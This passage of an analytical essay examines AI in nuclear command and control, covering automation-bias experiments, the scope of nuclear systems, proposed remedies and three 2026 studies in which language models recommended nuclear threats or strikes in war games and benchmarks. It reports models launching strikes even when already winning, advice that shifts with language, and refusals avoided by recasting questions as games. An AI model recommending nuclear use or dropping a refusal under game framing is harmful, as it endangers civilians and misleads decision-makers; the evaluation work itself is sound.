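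Omitting the option to wait may do the most damage, because within a few minutes radar would find no missiles, which would expose the other mistakes. The president can wait whether or not the list mentions it, but people under pressure tend to choose from the options they are given. Having several advisers may also help less than expected, because if five of them have read the same page and agree, their opinions all rest on one observation.

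Human staff also leave out doubts and forget options. During the 1979 false alarm, the doubts of officers in Colorado apparently took several minutes to reach the White House. Software could make such omissions more systematic, because a model used at every desk may omit the same kind of detail everywhere.

Saltini and Pan argue that a promise of human control offers "little more than an illusion of safety" unless states also keep the risk of an accidental launch below a numerical limit. Their judgment is too harsh, because the promise does rule out a launch that nobody ordered. But it would not have prevented any of the errors in this example.

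### Whether people trust machines too much

Whether a person catches an error depends partly on how much they trust the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite good reason to think it reliable.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found that people strongly tended to defer to an AI's advice. In their first experiment, 135 people played the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot, which had told them that it could make mistakes, agreed or disagreed with their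 answer at random. They then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answer 58.3% of the time. Their first answers were right in 72.1% of rounds, but accuracy fell to 53.8% when the robot disagreed, which is little better than guessing. Those who changed their answer had rated their initial confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs.

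Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to model real military procedure. Participants couldn't check the robot's advice and never learned whether they had been right. A duty officer with a second sensor is in a better position than the participants were, but a president reading a summary may not be.

People's reliance on AI can rise with some knowledge of it before falling with more. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft and were asked to identify it as friendly or hostile. Most then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst. The estimated chance that they would change their answer after AI advice was 20% for those with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. People also changed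 their answers more often in the harder rounds. About half of the advice was correct, so these figures include sensible changes of mind as well as mistakes.

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the aircraft test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

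| Measure | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The 3.9% figure understates the cadets' risk of making this mistake, because it includes rounds in which the AI's advice was right and they could not make it. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance that a cadet would follow it was about one in twelve. That is still less than half the rate for the public, and the estimates adjust for differences in practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI. Training may explain the gap, but the experiment can't show this, because people who choose a military academy may already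 differ from others.

The last row may overstate how much the cadets distrusted AI. If about half of the advice was correct, 44.4% of all these rounds is nearly nine in ten of the rounds with correct advice, so the count probably includes many cadets who had nothing to change because their first answer was already right. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the software from confidence in one's own answer.

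Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the researchers described the adviser, human or AI, as extensively tested, and 4.6% of the time when they described it as still in testing. This difference is sensible if the descriptions are true. Nuclear crews would have to rely on similar assurances, even though no feasible test can establish the very low error rates that nuclear warning requires.

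Another military study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, found the opposite of automation bias. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI system used to select targets. They tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than from the AI system, especially if many civilians were likely to be harmed. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

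In the comparison, these participants trusted the AI less than they trusted human officers, but they may still have trusted it too much. They also knew that they were in a study and that nobody would die.

The result is hard to reconcile with reports that Israeli officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target marked by Lavender. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting, think those early reports were probably wrong. In their view, the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept. If so, the problem was policy rather than bias in individual officers, and training those officers to be more sceptical would not have solved it. Horowitz and Kahn similarly attribute the 2003 Patriot accidents partly to an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings.

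### How far the results apply to nuclear crews

None of these experiments tested a nuclear warning crew. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) came closer with a tabletop exercise on AI in nuclear command. The players had more confidence in advice from humans than from machines, but the researchers did not measure the size of the difference.

Trained crews should do better than the public in some respects. They know their sensors and can compare one with another, and the results from West Point suggest that future officers are less likely to follow bad advice. But a crew would see its software give the right answer for years, whereas the AI in the aircraft experiments was wrong about half of the time. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system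 that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

The aircraft experiments also tested only one kind of automation bias, acting on wrong advice. Another is failing to act because a machine has raised no alert. In nuclear warning, people could overlook a real attack or fail to look for doubts that a summary left out. The evidence is therefore more reassuring about the duty officer, who receives a label and can check it, than about the president, who has less practice and no sensor to look at.

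Distrust of machines can also lead to fatal errors. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. In Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A nuclear crew could make the same mistake with software that correctly classified an alarm as false. Ideally, crews would trust software in proportion to its reliability, but this is difficult when nobody knows how reliable it is.

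### Where nuclear operations begin

The scope of a promise to control AI in nuclear operations depends on which operations count as nuclear. In American military doctrine, command and control of nuclear weapons includes "situation monitoring", which covers information on possible targets and "worldwide events of interest". Taken literally, this could include much of what American intelligence agencies do. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that China uses the term NC3 (nuclear command, control and communications) mainly for software and applications, whereas the American definition includes a broader range of infrastructure. Two governments could therefore agree to restrict AI in NC3 but mean different systems.

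John Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who led Project Maven, the Pentagon's first large AI programme, thinks the greater danger lies outside the nuclear system. In a September 2025 article for the Arms Control Association, he wrote that there was no evidence that any state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, but he considered it "all but certain" that AI would enter the systems around them. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, and a far larger number of conventional sensors, weapons and networks feed them information or could.

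Maven's computer-vision software, for example, helps analysts identify objects in images. Suppose it mistakes a column of fuel trucks for mobile missile launchers. An analyst includes the launchers in a routine report, and a language model later uses the report in an assessment of whether the adversary is preparing for nuclear war. Neither program is part of the nuclear system or recommends a launch. Yet the president is more likely to believe a false warning, and perhaps nobody at the emergency conference knows that AI contributed to that belief. Shanahan calls for an explicit disclosure whenever officials use generative AI in assessments that support the preparation of nuclear options.

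The Pentagon is also deliberately connecting conventional and nuclear systems. Its plan for Joint All-Domain Command and Control would link sensors and forces across the armed services, with AI helping to organise the data. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that integrating nuclear command and control is one of the plan's five lines of effort. This integration adds routes that help a genuine order get through, but those routes could also carry a conventional program's mistake to the president.

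The boundary is equally unclear for conventional attacks on nuclear forces. Ukrainian drones struck a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir in 2024 and heavy bombers at several air bases in June 2025. Russia had been using such bombers to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine, but they can also carry nuclear weapons. Russia's published nuclear policy lists attacks that would disrupt its nuclear response as possible grounds for nuclear use. Russia did not use nuclear weapons after either attack, so such strikes do not automatically lead to nuclear escalation. A similar attack by the United States would alarm Russian officers much more, because the United States could follow it with a nuclear strike.

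AI could make such strikes more likely without anyone intending them. Shereshevsky imagines human analysts who find 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 in a day. An officer approving the 50 might not know that one of them is a radar that also watches for nuclear missiles. A promise of human control over nuclear weapons wouldn't apply, because the officer isn't using one. But the strike could leave the other side unable to tell whether a nuclear attack was coming.

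A system should have nuclear safeguards if its errors could alter a warning, an assessment of the adversary's intentions or the president's list of options, or if they could lead to an attack on the adversary's nuclear forces or command system. Widening the definition to cover everything that might influence a president would not work, because it would include weather forecasts and television news. Conventional targeting software would need these safeguards only for certain targets. Commanders could keep a list of those targets and require senior approval to strike them, although compiling the list would depend on intelligence that may be wrong.

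### What each remedy would stop

The main proposals address different errors, so they are not really alternatives to one another.

| Remedy | An error it could stop | An error it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on AI by function | Software drafts the strike options and omits waiting | A conventional system outside the limits supplies a false assessment |
| Independent warning channels | A classifier mistakes a fire for missiles | A summary drops an officer's doubt |
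| Fail-safe reviews | A weakness survives because nobody has examined the whole chain | A fault appears after a software update |
| Audits and reporting | Officials rely on an assessment without knowing that AI wrote it | A new fault causes a false alarm |
| Longer decision time | A president orders a launch before radar can contradict the warning | Everyone misreads the adversary's intentions |
| Agreed definitions | Two governments make the same promise but mean different things | Any technical fault |

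Limits based on function would let software do some jobs but not others. A government might allow a classifier to sort sensor data but require people to write the strike options and always list waiting first. But a general-purpose language model can do either job, and staff who already use one for ordinary reports could turn to it for strike options when they are short of time. Wehsener and colleagues consider it unresolved whether rules should apply to the technology or to its uses. A ban on AI-written options would also prevent software from suggesting a peaceful option that everyone had overlooked.

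Independent warning channels would catch an omitted doubt only if the briefings were independent as well as the sensors. For instance, the duty officer could speak directly to the emergency conference, so that the president heard about the possible fire from the person who suspected it. The main objection is that channels will sometimes disagree, and a president with seven minutes may have no good way to choose between them. Saltini and Pan add that early regulation of nuclear power relied entirely on layers of backup systems and was less effective than it could have been, because regulators had not worked out which accidents were most likely.

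Fail-safe reviews are broader. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) describes them as comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews meant to make nuclear and related systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. A review could trace an error from the satellite to the president and find where uncertainty is left out of the reports. Reviewers could also insert a false report during an exercise and count how many people noticed, which would provide the evidence on nuclear crews that existing experiments lack.

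Isabelle Williams, who wrote the piece, acknowledges that AI upsets the assumptions behind earlier reviews, such as that engineers can adequately test a system and that it will then behave largely as designed. A review every few years could be out of date after the next software update, and few people understand both advanced AI and nuclear operations well enough to carry one out. Shanahan also warns that no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear system in a real crisis, and he considers exercises crucial but insufficient. These are reasons to repeat the reviews often, though repetition is expensive and a government can still ignore the findings.

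Audits and regular reports would help officials find out where AI is in use, but publishing details of the software in a warning system would show an adversary what to attack. Governments could reduce this risk by giving the details only to auditors with security clearance and publishing little more than the fact that an audit took place. Outsiders would then have to trust the auditors. As for the disclosures Shanahan wants, readers will stop noticing them if nearly every intelligence report carries a notice that AI helped to write it. A notice would be more useful if it identified which claims came from a model and linked them to the original evidence.

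Longer decision time is the only one of these remedies that gives people a chance to check the warning against what actually happens. AI could save some minutes in early warning, as Chatham House suggests, but the president might not get them. Commanders could use them to launch sooner, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that AI may shorten decisions so much that people have to rely on it to keep up. A government would have to reserve the extra minutes for deliberation in its procedures. The main objection, from states that fear losing their weapons or leaders in a first strike, is that waiting is dangerous. Extra time also does little to correct a mistaken view of an adversary's intentions if every source repeats it.

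Agreed definitions of human control would make states' promises easier to compare, but even perfect definitions would not stop a classifier from mistaking a fire for a missile. Su and colleagues note that states have not specified which actions must remain under human control. Some may mean that a person approves each action, and others that a person supervises and can intervene. Governments may prefer this ambiguity because a precise promise is easier to break. According to Shanahan, an early draft of an American-led declaration on military AI called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the final version did not mention nuclear weapons.

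### Checking another country's software

Governments can adopt most of these measures alone, but Lin doubts that an agreement to limit software could be verified. Suppose Russia promised not to use a language model to prepare strike options, and agreed to let American inspectors check. The inspectors would first need to see the software, which Russia would be unlikely to allow, because the same access could help the United States attack it. They would then have to confirm that the copy they had examined was the one in use. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, could help with this, because even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. If the codes matched on a later visit, the inspectors could be confident that nobody had altered the program, without reading it again.

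Matching codes would not show what the program does, or whether officers would use that computer in a crisis. Even full access would not be enough to tell, because neural networks are opaque and the same model could write both supply orders and strike options. Inspectors would have to watch continuously how people used it, inside one of the most secret rooms in the country.

Physical changes that give leaders more time, such as removing missiles from silos, are much easier to check. But the United States is replacing its silo missiles with new ones.

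## Whether AI models reproduce the taboo

A language model that drafts a president's briefing can influence a nuclear decision even though a person makes it. The model's training data include accounts of Hiroshima and essays on the nuclear taboo, but also decades of writing on how to fight and win a nuclear war. Whether the model has learned the taboo from these texts depends on how we define learning it.

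The easiest test is whether a model can explain the taboo. Any current model can, but this does not show that it would follow the taboo. A harder test is whether the model recommends restraint when someone asks it what to do. Passing this test proves little if a nuclear strike would bring retaliation or gain nothing, because a careful strategist with no moral objection would also hold back. The most demanding test is whether the model still recommends restraint when nuclear use would bring an advantage, as in the desert strike that distinguishes Tannenwald's taboo from rival explanations of non-use.

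Three studies from 2026 tested models in these ways, and their results look contradictory. In one, nuclear weapons were used in nearly every game. In another, models almost never recommended using a nuclear weapon. In the third, some models' answers depended on the language of the question.

### Twenty-one simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. One country loosely resembled the United States around 1960, with better technology and 1,944 warheads. The other resembled the Soviet Union, with a much larger army and 347 warheads. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the other side's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from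 the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne gave each action a number but showed the models only the descriptions. A limited nuclear strike on a military target was numbered 450, and all-out nuclear war 1,000. The side that took the more forceful action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

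At least one side reached 450 in all but one of the games (95%). In the exception, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns, and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Claude reached 450 in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%.

These figures do not measure how often models chose to use nuclear weapons, partly because Payne built accidents into the games. Whenever a model chose any nuclear action, including a threat, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps more forceful. A threatened strike could therefore become an actual one, and only the side that made the threat would be informed that it was an accident. Accidents happened in 86% of games, and Payne's tallies include their results. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, for example, but only Gemini chose it. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning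 in one game and several tactical strikes in another, and accidents turned both into all-out war. Some of the paper's footnotes still describe GPT-5.2 as choosing all-out war.

The 95% figure also covers every action from 450 upwards, and two of those are only threats, one to destroy major cities and the other a last warning before a strategic strike. A game could therefore count as nuclear use without anyone detonating a weapon.

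Even so, some of the strikes were clearly deliberate. In a contest over mineral rights, GPT-5.2 was behind on the final turn and chose a limited nuclear strike, writing that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It went on to win the game. Deadlines made a large difference to this model. In games without one, it reached 450 only 17% of the time and lost all four games against other models. In games that had to end by a fixed turn, it reached 450 every time and won six out of eight.

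Payne concludes that the taboo was "no impediment to nuclear escalation". All three models distinguished nuclear use from conventional war in their written reasoning, yet they crossed that line and usually stopped only just before all-out war. GPT-5.2 repeatedly described its strikes as limited to military targets and away from population centres, which fits the older rule against killing civilians better than a taboo on nuclear weapons, but Gemini threatened to launch at population centres. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly.

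The scenarios encouraged escalation. One included the statement that "success requires decisive nuclear action". Another included an acknowledgment that the taboo "exists for good reason", followed by an instruction to consider all options. The rules tracked territory and military forces but not civilian deaths, and a threat to destroy cities gained much less territory before anyone had used a nuclear weapon than afterward. However, the prompts cannot fully explain the escalation, because eight of the nine games without a deadline reached 450 even though their prompts contained neither of those passages.

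### Eight models on the same questions

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, used a simpler test in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They gave models a short description of a crisis and asked them to recommend one of five actions: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The models had no opponent to beat or score to improve.

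Two specialists in international relations wrote 76 crisis scenarios. The researchers varied which of the nine nuclear-armed states had to decide, and added sentences to some versions to increase the pressure. Eight models each answered every version five times, for a total of nearly 30,000 crisis answers per model. In one scenario, where Chinese conventional strikes had destroyed half of the American nuclear arsenal, Gemini recommended a nuclear threat but rejected a first strike as "an extreme and disproportionate escalation".

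| Model | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | Prompts on which all five answers agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% | 0% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.6% | 0.75% | 25% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 7.7% | 0.65% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 1.93% | 72% |
| GLM-4.7 | 21.9% | 0.98% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.1% | Under 0.01% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.0% | 0.74% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14.6% | 0.89% | 37% |

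The models chose a nuclear option, either a threat or actual use, in 8% to 23% of their answers, but almost all of these were threats. Jensen and colleagues call the rarity of nuclear use consistent with the taboo, but it is also consistent with deterrence, because an adversary such as China could retaliate. A model could always recommend a threat as a forceful option, and recommending a strike brought no advantage. The benchmark therefore tests restraint only when there is nothing to gain from nuclear use.

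The models did not always choose the answer that sounded most opposed to nuclear weapons. In another set of scenarios, every model advised states against acquiring nuclear weapons at least 99% of the time. But when asked whether to cooperate with an arms control agreement, GLM advised against it in 72% of its answers, Gemini in 69%, and Claude, which never recommended nuclear use, in 54%.

The models' advice also depended on which country they were advising. The average rate of nuclear threats and use was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. This gap is only limited evidence against a taboo, which would treat nuclear use as wrong for every country. Most of these answers were threats, which the taboo doesn't forbid, and the models may have been partly predicting what North Korea would do. Some states rely on threats of early nuclear use. In a small follow-up test, a quarter of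 the answers about China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

Pressure in the wording had less effect. Some versions included wording that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. This wording increased DeepSeek's rate of nuclear threats and use by about 8 percentage points and the rates for GPT-5.2 and GLM by about 4. It had no statistically significant effect on the other five models.

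### When the same model changes its answer

All five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis prompts. Some disagreements were minor, such as a conventional threat in one run and conventional force in another. But on 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek, the figure was 42%.

A model's answers could differ between runs because the researchers shuffled the options each time and used a setting that leaves considerable randomness in the model's choice of words. The order probably had only a small effect, because each position in the list received about 17% to 23% of the crisis answers, and an even split would be 20%. Most of the inconsistency therefore seems to come from randomness in the choice of words. A less random setting would make the answers more repeatable, but it could hide that another answer was almost as likely.

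An official learns little about what such a model tends to recommend from a single answer. Suppose the model recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of runs on a particular question. An official who asks once will probably get a different recommendation, but has a 67% chance of seeing the threat at least once in five runs. A staff member who favoured that option could keep asking until it appeared and then put only that answer in the briefing.

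Repeating the question and reporting every answer would deal with this problem, but a model that answers consistently is not necessarily cautious. Gemini gave the most consistent answers in the benchmark and also recommended nuclear use most often.

### A strike that always wins

Touchent (2026) removed the threat of retaliation in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*. A model advises a country, Alpha, which is competing with another country, Beta, for an invented resource. Each round, both countries choose a level of pressure from 0 (doing nothing) to 8 (full-scale war). Only Alpha can go further, to level 9, which arms its nuclear weapons, and level 10, which launches them. Beta has no nuclear weapons and no way to retaliate.

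Touchent wrote the first nine rounds in advance, so the model decides only the last one, with Alpha's weapons already armed. According to the prompt, Alpha's leaders expect to win, and a launch eliminates Beta and wins immediately. There is no mention of civilians or morality. Alpha is losing in one version, with 10% of the resource to Beta's 55%, tied at 30% in another, and ahead by 55% to 10% in the third.

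Nine models played each version 30 times in each of four languages. This table gives the launch rates for five of them in English and Japanese.

| Model | Alpha losing (English / Japanese) | Tied (English / Japanese) | Alpha winning (English / Japanese) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% / 0% | 33% / 0% | 7% / 0% |
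| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 97% |

The other four models (Gemini Flash 3, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2) behaved much like GPT-5.2, launching in at least 68% of runs in every version and language.

The version in which Alpha is already winning is the most troubling. A country gains ground only by choosing a higher level than its opponent, so Alpha can keep its lead by matching Beta's maximum of 8. Touchent describes launching as the optimal move in every case, but here it achieves nothing the leaders asked for, because Alpha is certain to win either way. GPT-5.2 still launched in all 30 English runs. In one explanation in Japanese, it correctly noted that the game set no penalty for launching, but a model that had reproduced the taboo would have counted the launch itself as a reason not to do it.

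The losing version best tests whether a model will hold back when a launch would benefit Alpha, because only a launch can prevent defeat. In English, Opus held back when Alpha was tied or winning but launched in 90% of the games Alpha was losing. In Japanese, it accepted defeat in more than half of the losing games, once explaining that a launch would cross a moral line. Haiku held back in 27 of its 30 losing games in English, but this may not reflect restraint, because it launched more often when the sides were tied than when Alpha was losing. That pattern makes little sense morally or strategically, and Haiku may sometimes have overlooked the winning move.

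Restraint in these games could also come from the rule against killing civilians, since a launch destroys the whole country. Sonnet's and Opus's explanations often mentioned civilian deaths. In one losing game, Sonnet's explanation also included the objection that a nuclear first strike on a country without nuclear weapons would destroy an international norm. That objection is much closer to Tannenwald's taboo. Touchent tested only nuclear attacks. A version in which level 10 was an equally deadly conventional attack would help distinguish the two motives.

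### Why Japanese made a difference

Across the tied and winning versions, the three Claude models launched 52 times in 180 English runs and 5 times in 180 Japanese runs. To find out whether the difference came from the language of the prompt or the language of the reasoning, Touchent gave Sonnet the winning version again with an instruction to reason in either English or Japanese.

| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
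|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 93% launched | 37% launched |
| Japanese prompt | 80% launched | 7% launched |

Most of the effect came from the language of the reasoning. Another Claude model had translated the prompts, but poor translation does not explain the effect, because both results in the top row used the same English text apart from the instruction. However, Touchent could see only the reasoning the model displayed, and the model may have done some hidden reasoning in another language.

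The one-sentence instruction itself also had a large effect. Sonnet launched in 40% of English runs without it, and in 93% when told to think and write its analysis in English, which it would presumably have done anyway. An organisation could therefore change its AI system's nuclear advice unintentionally by making a small change to the system's standing instructions.

Touchent thinks Japanese brings out different associations with nuclear weapons. Japanese speakers use the prefix *hibaku* for people and things exposed to the atomic bombings, attaching it to words such as "piano" and "streetcar". In the winning version, 80% of Sonnet's Japanese explanations used moral vocabulary, compared with 43% of its English ones. But the models hardly ever mentioned the bombings. The Japanese word for Hiroshima appears once in 8,646 explanations. Touchent suggests that Japanese changes the models' general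 style of reasoning rather than prompting them to recall history.

Moral language was associated with restraint. In the English runs of the winning version, Sonnet launched in 1 of 13 runs when it used moral language and in 11 of 17 when it didn't. But the model produces the explanation and the decision together, so this can't show that moral reasoning caused the restraint.

Switching from English to another language lowered some models' launch rates and raised others'. In the winning version, French reduced Sonnet's rate to zero but raised Gemini Pro's from 53% to 100%. In the tied version, Portuguese raised Opus's rate from zero to 30%. French, Brazilian and Japanese officials could therefore get different advice from the same model, and a developer that tested it only in English might not find out.

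### Why the results differ so much

GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, and its results range from almost never using nuclear weapons to almost always using them.

| | Simulated crises | Benchmark | Board game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | A nuclear power, played by a model | An adversary described in the scenario | A country that cannot retaliate |
| Options | 30, from surrender to all-out nuclear war | Five, including a nuclear threat | 11, from doing nothing to a launch |
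| The model's role | National leader | Adviser on nuclear decisions | Adviser in an academic game |
| Reward for nuclear use | Often territory | None | Immediate victory |
| GPT-5.2's result | Reached 450 in 64% of its games | Nuclear use in under 0.01% of answers | Launched in 93% to 100% of runs, depending on version and language |

Payne counts games in which either side reaches 450 at least once, whereas Jensen and colleagues count individual answers. Payne's models made about 650 decisions, and an appendix lists only 28 turns on which a model chose 450 or above and the game then continued. Even if both sides had also chosen 450 or above on the last turn of every game, the total would be about 11% of decisions. A model can therefore reach 450 in most of its games while choosing lower options on most turns.

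The benchmark and the board game both report percentages of single decisions, so the counting can't explain the gap between them. The most likely explanation is the reward for a nuclear strike. In the board game, a launch always wins, nobody can retaliate, and the leaders have asked for a win. In the benchmark, a strike wins nothing and may start a nuclear war. Payne's games fall in between, because the opponent could retaliate but forceful action often gained territory. GPT-5.2's response to deadlines also fits, because nuclear use became more attractive to it when a losing position was about to become final.

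The results also depend on the options models are given. A model in the benchmark could seem firm by recommending a nuclear threat, without using a weapon. In the board game, Alpha had already armed its weapons and made its threat in round nine, so the remaining choice was whether to carry it out. A list of options also introduces nuclear use to a model that might never have raised it. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the list and propose something else, only 1 of the 40 alternatives had a nuclear element, although most of the alternatives came from scenarios that were not about escalation. Open questions would come closer to testing Tannenwald's strictest version of the taboo, in which nobody considers nuclear use at all.

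The comparison has other weaknesses. To save money, Touchent set GPT-5.2 to reason only briefly. The studies also took place months apart, and companies can update a model without changing its name. But these differences alone seem unlikely to move the same model from almost never to almost always.

GPT-5.2 therefore refrains from using nuclear weapons when doing so brings no reward, but uses them when doing so guarantees victory. The Iran survey suggests that many people would also use them. But its respondents were choosing whether to save soldiers' lives, whereas GPT-5.2 launched to win a contest it could have won without launching.

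### Playing a role and advising a government

The most serious objection to these experiments is that a model may behave differently when playing a role in a game than when advising a government. A model told to win a contest over an invented mineral may be like a chess player, who can sacrifice pieces without being careless about human life. Payne also gave the models characters to play. One leader's profile described him as unpredictable and dramatic, with a high tolerance for risk, so a model that played him recklessly could have been following the profile.

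Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its distinctive style in either role. Different models also behaved very differently when given the same profiles and scenarios. This suggests that the script did not determine the results, but it doesn't show how the models would behave without a script.

Assigning a model the role of adviser does not solve the problem. Touchent told the models that they were advisers, as did Jensen and colleagues, but GPT-5.2 gave almost opposite advice in the two studies. The description of the situation evidently mattered more than the assigned role.

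Touchent used a game partly because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer direct questions about launching a nuclear strike. This supports the objection, since it suggests that the game removed a restraint that a serious question would trigger. It is also concerning because an official who met a refusal could reword the request as an exercise. Governments also cannot count on models to refuse direct questions. When Jensen and colleagues asked directly for recommendations on nuclear policy, the models explicitly refused only six times in about 380,000 responses.

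The elite players in the Cold War games that Reid Pauly studied were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. This makes it harder to dismiss the models' results as just a product of playing a game. If people show some restraint in a war game, a model that shows none has not fully reproduced their behaviour, although those players had different rules.

How models behave in simulations also matters directly if planners use them to run simulations. Payne hopes researchers can eventually test ideas about deterrence by having models play thousands of games. In his own games, opponents reduced their level of force after only a quarter of nuclear actions. That may be largely because the models never make concessions, so a planner who took the result as a forecast might conclude too quickly that nuclear threats usually backfire. Payne says researchers would first have to check where the models' reasoning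 matches people's.

None of the three studies put the same questions to people. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. They found that the models could be more aggressive, but the game had no nuclear options. That year, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested models in conflicts between invented countries and found that most of the models escalated, in rare cases to nuclear use. Both studies tested models that are now far out of date, so they are useful mainly for showing where the worry began.

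Payne also considers whether the models' behavior shows how fragile the human taboo is. Perhaps people would abandon it too under enough pressure, and no crisis has yet been severe enough to make them. That may be true, but 21 games between language models are not evidence for it. Payne also suggests that the taboo depends partly on fear and horror, which models can describe but may not feel.

The 2026 results will also become outdated. Payne expected newer versions to replace his models soon, and Touchent ran every test on 1 March 2026. Jensen and colleagues warn that a system with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the basic model. A government would therefore have to test the complete system in every language its staff use, and test it again after each update. The tests would also have to include cases in which a nuclear strike would succeed, because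 a model that seems safe when a strike would gain nothing can still recommend one when it would win.

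## Whether the taboo can transfer to other uses of AI

Norm transfer means extending an accepted prohibition to a new weapon, actor or activity. Only a small part of the military use of AI is in nuclear operations, but many campaigners hope restraint in that area will spread to armed drones, cyber attacks and the choice of targets in conventional wars.

People who say the nuclear taboo could transfer to other uses of AI may mean the taboo itself or only the rule that a human must decide. A person can want a human to approve every drone strike without thinking that drone strikes are wrong, so the rule could spread without the taboo.

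### Grafting, analogy and imitation

The political scientist Richard Price used "grafting" to mean attaching a new prohibition to one that people already accept. He described it as a mix of "genealogical heritage and conscious manipulation" (quoted in Solovyeva and Hynek 2023, *When stigmatization does not work*). His main example was the campaign against anti-personnel landmines in the 1990s. Campaigners argued that mines, like weapons of mass destruction, threaten large numbers of people, kill indiscriminately and tend to escape their owners' control. Grafting works by association, so it can succeed even when the resemblance is loose.

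Extending a rule from nuclear weapons to other uses of AI by analogy requires both cases to share the feature that justifies the rule. One argument for human control of nuclear weapons is that the taboo forbids their use except perhaps in an extreme case, and someone has to judge whether that case has arisen. This argument doesn't carry over well to ordinary combat, because the laws of war allow soldiers to kill enemy combatants, so a decision to fire at one is not an exception to a ban. The decision still requires judging who is a combatant and how many civilians may die, but software might eventually do this as well as a soldier.

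The argument about how much harm an error could cause transfers better, though only to some weapons. A single armed drone can't start an exchange that destroys cities within an hour. Thousands of drones acting together might do far more damage, which would make the comparison with nuclear weapons more reasonable.

Governments can also copy an institution, such as a treaty, a negotiating forum or an inspection system. People sometimes propose an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Such an agency may work badly for AI even if everyone agrees on the prohibition it enforces, because anyone with a copy of a program can make another, while nuclear material is scarce and inspectors can weigh it.

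### What helped the nuclear norm

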